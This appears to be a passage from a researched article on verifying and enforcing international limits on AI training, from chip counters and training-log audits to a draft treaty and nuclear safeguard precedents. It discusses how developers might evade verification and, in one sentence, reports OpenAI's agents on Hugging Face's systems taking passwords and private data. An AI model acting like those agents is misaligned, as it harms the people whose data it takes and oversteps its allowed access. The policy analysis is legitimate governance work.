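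Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose the log of the 100-day run has 10,000 segments of about 14 minutes each, and the developer has falsified 5 percent of them. If inspectors re-run 60 random segments, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.95^60, or less than 5 percent. Those 60 segments are 0.6 percent of the run, and 1,000 H100s could repeat them in about 17 days. A developer that falsified only 1 percent of the segments would escape detection more than half the time, and inspectors would need to re-run about 300 segments to have the same chance of catching it.

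Repeated calculations on AI chips don't always give exactly the same result, because tiny rounding differences build up. Inspectors must therefore accept small discrepancies, and a cheat may be able to hide something within them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes detecting data and code designed to fool a partial re-run as an open research problem.

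Even an accurate log also does not rule out a second run that the developer never logged. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done, using power meters and other sensors. This requires precise instruments. At Colossus 2, the largest known site, an error of 1 percent would leave about 14,750 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 200 days. Inspectors would have to search separately for undeclared data centres.

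### A data centre that both sides trust

Few developers would hand their weights and training data to a foreign inspector. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique for proving a statement without revealing anything else, would solve this in principle, but they take far too much computation for a frontier training run. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests using a building instead to keep the weights and data secret during an inspection.

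Both sides would inspect this data centre and its hardware until each was satisfied that the other had not tampered with anything. Special-purpose devices in ordinary data centres would record evidence of what the chips there had done. The developer would encrypt this evidence and send it to the trusted centre, where agreed software would check it, for example by re-running segments of a log. Only the agreed answer, such as "the run stayed below the limit", would leave the building.

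The main difficulty is trusting the machines, because each side has to rule out hidden flaws in chips that the other side or its allies may have designed or made. But the trusted centre can be small, since it repeats only samples of the work, and a few thousand chips are easier to guard and take apart than a few million.

### Controls built into the chip

The most intrusive proposals would build enforcement into the chip. The chip could count its own operations, stop at a set limit, or run only with a valid licence. The H100 already has counters for operations and network traffic, but its makers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can tamper with them.

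One design scatters 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which blocks an essential function unless it receives regular authorisation. Each circuit would need 40,000 transistors, so together they would use 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari doubts that circuits this small could also resist physical attacks. Another design puts the AI chip and a separate processor in a sealed case that destroys its secret keys if someone opens it. A third slows an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal speed.

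These controls call for caution because they would enforce a rule as well as check it. A government that can stop a forbidden training run can also disable another country's hospitals or banks if they depend on the same chips. Some designs would require approval from several governments, but Ansari rates such schemes as speculative.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms, some of them in more than one category because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

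| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, refusing cloud customers, export controls |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, location by signal delay, a register of chips |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, checking training logs, sealed guard processors, hardware off-switches |
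| Speculative | Training that starts only when several parties approve it, limits on networking built into chips |

One draft treaty would confine AI training to monitored sites. The tools such a treaty would need most are mostly in the "needs research" row. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of them were in use. Counting from Ansari's paper of April 2026, that would be between late 2031 and 2034. By then, the few countries that now dominate chip-making may no longer be able to impose such a design on everyone else.

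Devices that attach to existing chips could arrive sooner, because nobody would have to wait for old hardware to wear out. This probably explains much of the difference between that estimate and the more optimistic Oxford one. Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that a treaty will have to cover even secret military uses.

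Baker and colleagues would combine six layers of verification, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network cables between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

If each of the six layers had only a 30 percent chance of catching a violation and they were independent, a violation would go undetected by all six about 12 percent of the time. They wouldn't be fully independent, since a government that staffs a secret project with loyal people protects it from both whistleblowers and interviewers. Still, the last three layers need no new technology, and a frontier project employs many people who might reveal a violation.

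Nobody has yet shown that any of these mechanisms can withstand a determined state, but Ansari argues that they don't have to be impossible to break. A check works against smugglers if defeating it costs more than they stand to gain. They can gain a lot, since a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally and reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China in October, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Against a state, the aim is for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find. A well-equipped laboratory can open and alter a few chips, but hardly thousands. A flaw secretly added at the factory would be a bigger danger because it would affect every chip.

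### Privacy, secrets, security and sales

Monitoring cloud customers exposes information about people who have done nothing wrong, and a government could use the same records to find dissidents or favour a company. Supporters of monitoring would reduce this risk by counting chip-hours instead of reading code, and by covering only very large users. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which excludes nearly every university and small business. These users would stay exempt only if the threshold stayed high, and better algorithms will create pressure to lower it.

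Trade secrets are harder to protect. Stronger checks require more detail about a model and its training, and Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. A trusted data centre would reduce the conflict, but the developer would still send its most valuable files to a site that a rival government had helped build.

Any function that reports from inside a chip might also give attackers a way in. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors", which the company denies having. Security specialists say location checks need not weaken a chip or reveal customers' data. A ping needs much less access than remote control, but researchers have repeatedly broken secure hardware such as Intel's SGX, which was supposed to protect data even from a computer's owner.

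*The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes, from an earlier version, says only that the act does not require mechanisms that hinder the chip, such as a kill switch, so a manufacturer could still add one. Foreign buyers who worry about American control would want a prohibition.

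Such worries have already hurt sales of Nvidia's H20 in China, and buyers elsewhere might also prefer a Huawei chip that doesn't report to a server. The clearest complaint so far is about a different rule. Nvidia has reportedly told cloud companies abroad to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, and a Singapore provider said that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business". There is much less evidence that location checks drive customers away.

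Baker and colleagues answer that verification could increase sales. The US government now blocks chip sales to whole countries because it can't tell harmless uses from military ones. If it could, it might let American companies sell to many more buyers. But that would require checking what the chips are used for, and a location check can't do that.

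## A draft treaty to confine AI training to monitored sites

The most complete plan for using such checks is a draft treaty, which no government has signed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the growth of AI abilities worldwide, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group known for arguing that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

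Under the draft treaty, governments would identify large computing clusters through registers, monitor them with inspectors, confine them to declared sites and enforce these limits, with military strikes as a last resort. They would be acting before superintelligence had caused any harm, because it does not exist yet.

### Why the limits fit together

The treaty limits the total computation in a training run. It also bars anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site.

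| Training compute | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 6 months |

The times assume that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, as in the earlier examples, so 16 chips sustain 6.4 × 10^15:

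- 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days
- 10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or 5 years

Someone with an unregistered cluster just under the limit could therefore pass the reporting threshold within weeks, but would need years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run about two and a half times as fast because they use lower-precision numbers. At that speed, the cluster would pass the reporting threshold in 7.3 days and reach the banned level in two years, a much thinner margin.

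A lower limit on chips would be safer but harder to enforce. The drafters expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily but to struggle to find those with fewer than 100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely break the rule by accident.

The treaty is weakest on existing models. Many of them are open-weight, so it can only try to stop people from improving them much. But 16 chips could reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in six months, or in about ten weeks at the drafters' faster rate. Training spread over many small sites would also weaken any limit on cluster size.

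The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. A training run of that size takes about 290 H100s for 100 days and would cost less than $2 million at the rental price used earlier. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded this limit. The drafters set it this low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same computation.

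Before a training run in the monitored band, the developer would have to hand over its code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could exempt safe projects, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

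### Finding and moving the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, register it and bring it to a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but inspectors and cameras would be added. Smaller clusters, below about 1,000 H100-equivalents, would move to shared sites, where their owners could still use them remotely. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chip. A broken chip would still count until officials certified its destruction.

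The drafters' timetable is slower than their legal deadline. It starts with clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then reaches those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. A cluster of 100 chips that officials had not yet found could pass 10^24 FLOP in under ten months.

Smuggled chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. Even if officials found 99 percent of 100,000 smuggled chips, the remaining 1,000 could together complete a forbidden training run every month.

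Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty would normally allow chip sales between members and block sales to outsiders, which gives countries a reason to join. Rules for chip-making machines would be stricter, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

Inspectors at the declared sites would use the methods described in the previous section. If these could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Since most of the methods are unfinished, a treaty that took effect soon would require keeping inspectors permanently on site or leaving a great many chips idle.

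### Restricting research

Limits on chips would become less effective if algorithms kept improving. At the sixfold yearly pace estimated earlier, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within about a year and a half to give the same protection. The treaty therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training outside monitored sites, faster AI chips and better ways to make them. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research, a rule that would invite a First Amendment challenge in the United States.

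Inspectors would detect little of this research by counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, which is half the number the treaty leaves unmonitored. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale.

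Most of the 28 checks in Scher's catalogue therefore target people and organisations. They include interviews with researchers, resident auditors, AI tools that search a company's code for banned work, and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The number of people to watch is manageable, perhaps tens of thousands.

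Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, to 10 percent of its former pace, algorithms would improve by about 20 percent a year instead of sixfold, and the limits could hold for years. This informal guess is about human researchers. AI systems that can do the research themselves have no careers to put at risk, and they are easy to copy and hard to detect.

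### Who decides and who punishes

An Executive Council would run the treaty, with only the United States and China as members at first. Its decisions would need the consent of every member. In an emergency, the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council agreed to it.

The need for consensus is a serious weakness. Surprise inspections require the council's approval, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. Either country could also block a formal finding that it had violated the treaty. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on the inspectors already at declared sites.

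Punishment would begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. It would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat was over, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Members could take the same measures against countries that never joined. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

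The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That could turn a dispute about how to count FLOP into a justification for an attack, although the attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. A threat to bomb data centres in the United States or China is also hard to believe, because both countries have nuclear weapons.

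### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Governments that reject this treaty today might want something like it later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also helped draft the treaty, identifies 15 pathways, in four groups, that could make such an agreement impossible, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. A "dangerous" model here includes one that could help build a catastrophic successor.

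| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; new methods and heavier use of inference | Training across many sites; failed research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive on its own | | |
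| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

AI hardware is still fairly easy to monitor, because most AI computing power sits in a few large data centres and few factories make the chips. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more owners, and governments that expect a ban might hide stockpiles at military sites.

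The evidence on algorithms is more worrying. Barnett cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains from threefold to sixtyfold, and nobody can make a method secret again once it has been published.

The evidence on dangerous models is mostly about how easily models spread. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines, and a developer has no way to prove to a rival country that it has deleted them all. In July OpenAI struggled even to find every running copy of its own research model.

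The treaty lets people run existing models freely because, in August 2025, its drafters saw no obvious sign that those models could do much to advance superintelligence. That judgement may already be out of date. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times. If existing models can do AI research, inspectors would also have to check what people run on permitted chips, which the drafters admit would be far more intrusive.

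The political group is the most speculative because it concerns decisions leaders have not yet made. Barnett points to heavy lobbying by AI companies and an AI-written news site, apparently funded by an AI company, that set out to discredit critics.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that current policy has the wrong priorities. American controls focus on hardware, while the five pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve algorithms or finished models. Barnett also wants governments to keep chip-making concentrated in a few countries, but the export controls that serve this aim have given China another reason to build its own supply chain.

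### One laboratory for the world, or one for a country

Governments could also allow frontier training to continue at only one site. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed this in 2023 as the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Its members would ban advanced AI development everywhere else and share the benefits of what the consortium built. The proposal left open how to persuade governments to agree. MAGIC would need almost as much inspection as the MIRI treaty, because inspectors would still have to check that nobody was training a rival model.

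The phrase "CERN for AI", which refers to the European physics laboratory, has several meanings. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, used it in 2024 for a single civilian project in which many countries and companies pool their resources, possibly across several sites. European politicians often use it to mean shared computing centres for researchers, which would add sites without closing any. The comparison is also awkward because CERN publishes its results, while a laboratory with the world's most capable model would have to guard the model's weights.

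Scher and colleagues reject a joint laboratory for now because an international team would not know how to make superintelligence safe either. But they list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending the halt.

A national project would be easier to set up than a treaty, because one government could use its existing secrecy laws and would need no foreign inspectors. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or surpasses people. But such a project would confine development only at home, and its purpose would be to win a race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see it as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it.

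### Power, theft and lost benefits

Any of these plans would give a few people great power. Under the MIRI treaty, the United States and China could amend the text for every other member. Countries such as India or France could suggest changes but not block them. Scher and colleagues answer that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good argument against an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that two governments should make the rules alone. Adding members to the council would spread the power, though each new member would bring another veto. A single laboratory would concentrate power even more, since whoever ran it would also control the strongest models.

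Critics also worry that one site would be a single target for thieves, but several sites are not necessarily safer. If five laboratories each had a 5 percent chance per year of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. A single laboratory would be safer unless its own risk was higher than that. Its risk might be higher, because intelligence agencies would concentrate on it and a joint laboratory would employ staff from rival countries. Under the MIRI treaty, thieves would have less to gain, since the sites would hold existing models and no stronger ones, but foreign inspectors could still learn military or commercial secrets there.

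The treaty's drawbacks are easier to see than its benefits. People would keep today's chatbots and could go on developing specialised medical AI, but they would lose any discoveries that stronger general models might have made possible. Scher and colleagues justify this by saying that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. In one survey they cite, only 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. Even a 1 percent chance of extinction would justify great sacrifices if a halt removed it, but a halt might only postpone the danger. Safety researchers would gain time, but they could not study the stronger models that worry them most.

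### Resilience instead of restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They think attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands are brittle, because governments have to watch more and more people as training gets cheaper, and a single leak can defeat the policy. They would rather build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whoever causes it, for instance by securing software and detecting attacks early.

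In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents on its own systems, which offers some support for this view, though the agents had already taken passwords and private data. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, will favour the attacker, and that attackers may have a head start even where defence eventually wins. British officials received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, so defenders may not have decades to adapt.

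Better defences would be useful whichever side is right. The two sides disagree about whether they would be enough, which depends mainly on whether AI could soon outwit the people defending against it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is unlikely, and argue that drastic restrictions would make the world less safe if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

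A treaty without both the United States and China would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint halt that other countries ignored might last a couple of years. The drafters concede that neither government is worried enough to sign, so they suggest building up to the treaty in six stages. The second stage includes secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and negotiations on limits come in the third.

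In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese infrastructure, the channel could help Washington persuade Beijing that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. It would work only if both sides knew what counted as an incident and who would answer. On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover testing models before release, but did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

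The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding would not limit AI training.

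Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying a broader forum. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit on November 27 and 28, 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

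- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these would limit the size of a training run or where it takes place. Independent checks could become a form of monitoring if the experts had the access that METR lacked at OpenAI. The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which together account for most of the chip supply chain apart from Taiwan.

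Past international agreements on AI have been weak. In 2023 Britain persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park, but the summit was not meant to produce binding rules, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Turobov (2025) notes in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* that the G20's 2019 AI principles were not binding either.

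Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026.

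## International control of nuclear material since 1946

The closest precedent for confining a technology to watched sites is the control of uranium and plutonium, the materials used in nuclear bombs. American officials began planning it within months of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, which killed more than 100,000 people, so by the measure used here governments acted *after harm*. A few people had tried to start earlier. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to open talks with the Soviet Union. Roosevelt came away suspecting that Bohr was a security risk.

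Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb because less than 1 percent of it is uranium-235, the kind whose atoms split easily. A country can raise that share in an enrichment plant, or it can run uranium through a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium. Both processes are also used to produce nuclear power, which is why control has always been difficult.

### The plan for an international owner

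In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants had set out to make inspection work, but they concluded unanimously that it could not work on its own.

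The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that a country which had promised not to build bombs could still legally mine uranium, enrich it and make plutonium, so inspectors would have to work out what it intended to do with the product. A single enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check staff as well as instruments. Good scientists would not take a job whose motive was "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind and would not recognise a new kind of plant.

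The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own and run everything dangerous: uranium mines, enrichment plants, reactors that made plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could have used radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and, under licence, operated some power stations. The Authority would have generated about half of the world's nuclear power.

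An international monopoly would make the inspectors' work much simpler. A uranium mine run by anyone else would be illegal whatever its purpose, so its discovery alone would be a sufficient warning. The draft AI treaty treats large chip clusters outside declared sites the same way. Inspection would also be easier because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so no country would gain a great advantage by seizing those on its soil if the system collapsed.

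The plan had at least one technical mistake. Licensed power stations were to use "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought nobody could turn into a bomb without a major industrial effort. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this kind of denaturing isn't technically possible.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the speech he gave on June 14, he kept the international authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no Security Council veto should protect them. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

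Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, though it probably mattered little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the UN would break down anyway and the other powers would have to decide whether to go to war.

The order of the steps was a more serious problem. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, but the United States would stop making bombs only once the whole system was working. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that the plan required them to give up both at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have left the plan early with the information and all its bombs.

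Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, with all countries first banning atomic weapons and destroying their stocks within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. In July he told a UN committee that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. His plan would have come close to relying on promises, as the later ban on biological weapons does.

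Gromyko's fullest reply is in the UN *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He argued that the American plan would preserve a monopoly, and that Washington was using continued bomb production to pressure other countries. He accepted that an inspection agency could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but said that decisions on punishment had to stay with the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

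Some of these objections were fair, but meeting them would probably not have produced a treaty. Stalin had been fully committed to building a Soviet bomb since August 1945. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Many American officials were no keener on an agreement. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought Soviet industry was far too backward to catch up soon.

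The UN's atomic commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none on December 30, 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report still needed the Security Council's approval, where Soviet opposition blocked it. Over the next few years, several American generals and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The two countries' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

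Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown American bombers where to strike, which the Soviets could not accept. Zaidi and Dafoe concede that one failed negotiation is weak evidence for a general rule, but the same conflict between openness and security would arise if Chinese inspectors entered an American data centre.

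### How inspectors keep count

The UN commission closed in 1952. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, and Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes its measures as partial. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Every other member gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, known as safeguards, which became the IAEA's main job.

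Mines, enrichment plants and reactors all stayed in national hands, which is exactly the arrangement the consultants of 1946 had called hopeless. The model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, and its only purpose is to check that none of it goes into explosives. In practice this works as follows:

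1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives inspectors the design of each plant.
2. The operator records everything that enters or leaves, and regularly measures what is there.
3. Inspectors check the books and measure a sample of the material themselves.
4. Between visits, cameras watch the storage areas, and numbered seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

The calculation is the one a shopkeeper uses. The amount missing equals the opening stock, plus deliveries, minus shipments, minus the closing stock.

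The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to judge how much missing nuclear material matters. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the agency's definition as roughly the amount from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and it allows for losses in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg is not an especially cautious figure.

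Inspectors also have a deadline to detect missing material, based on how long a country would need to turn it into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes the agency's pessimistic assumption that the country has already built the secret workshops it needs and tested every other component. Separated plutonium could then be ready within weeks, so the agency aims to detect a loss within a month. The target is three months for plutonium still in used reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

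Counting sealed fuel rods is easy. Measuring liquids and powders in a large plant is not. Suppose a factory extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel and the measurements are accurate to 1 percent:

- 1 percent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg
- 80 kg ÷ 8 kg = 10 significant quantities.

Enough plutonium for ten bombs could therefore go missing in a year without showing up in the accounts. Inspectors reduce this risk by taking inventory more often and relying more on cameras and seals. Inspectors of a giant data centre would likewise need other checks besides a power meter.

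The system costs little to run. The International Atomic Energy Agency has roughly 300 inspectors for the whole world, as many as the consultants of 1946 wanted for one plant. But it inspects countries with nuclear weapons the least. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the five recognised nuclear powers open only selected facilities and may withdraw material from them. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept checks only on particular items. An AI agreement on this model would apply the weakest checks to the United States and China, the leading developers of AI.

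The agency also cannot punish anyone. Its board can report a violation to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish still applies.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a party to the treaty, and inspectors visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year without finding anything wrong. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a secret weapons programme that employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

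Much of Iraq's enrichment equipment consisted of calutrons, machines with enormous magnets that the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. The consultants had feared that inspectors would miss a new method, but in Iraq inspectors missed an obsolete one that nobody expected to be revived. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi guards fired over their heads.

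Iraq had also planned to use its declared material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it started a rushed project to take highly enriched fuel, about enough for one bomb, from its research reactors between two inspections. Inspectors visited every six months, which was too infrequent to meet a one-month deadline for detecting diversion. The war ended the project first, so nobody knows whether they would have caught it in time.

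The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that countries may choose to sign. Those that sign must declare uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, relevant research and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can identify single particles of enriched uranium years after the work has stopped.

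By about 2021 the protocol was in force in 136 countries, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards, according to the American Nuclear Society. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe a further step, the "State-level concept", in which the agency uses everything it knows about a country to plan inspections instead of treating each plant separately.

Inspectors can detect a violation without being able to stop it, as happened in North Korea. In 1992, laboratory analysis revealed that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspicious sites, and North Korea refused. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

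### Confining enrichment in Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran came closer than any other to the arrangement that AI treaty drafters have in mind. It allowed Iran to continue enriching uranium, but only at one site, within numerical limits and under constant monitoring. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

| | Before the talks | Under the agreement | Duration of limit |
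|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment sites | Natanz and Fordow | Natanz only | 15 years |
| Centrifuges (enriching machines) | About 19,000 installed | 5,060 enriching | 10 years |
| Highest enrichment | 20 percent | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 300 kg, as a uranium compound | 15 years |

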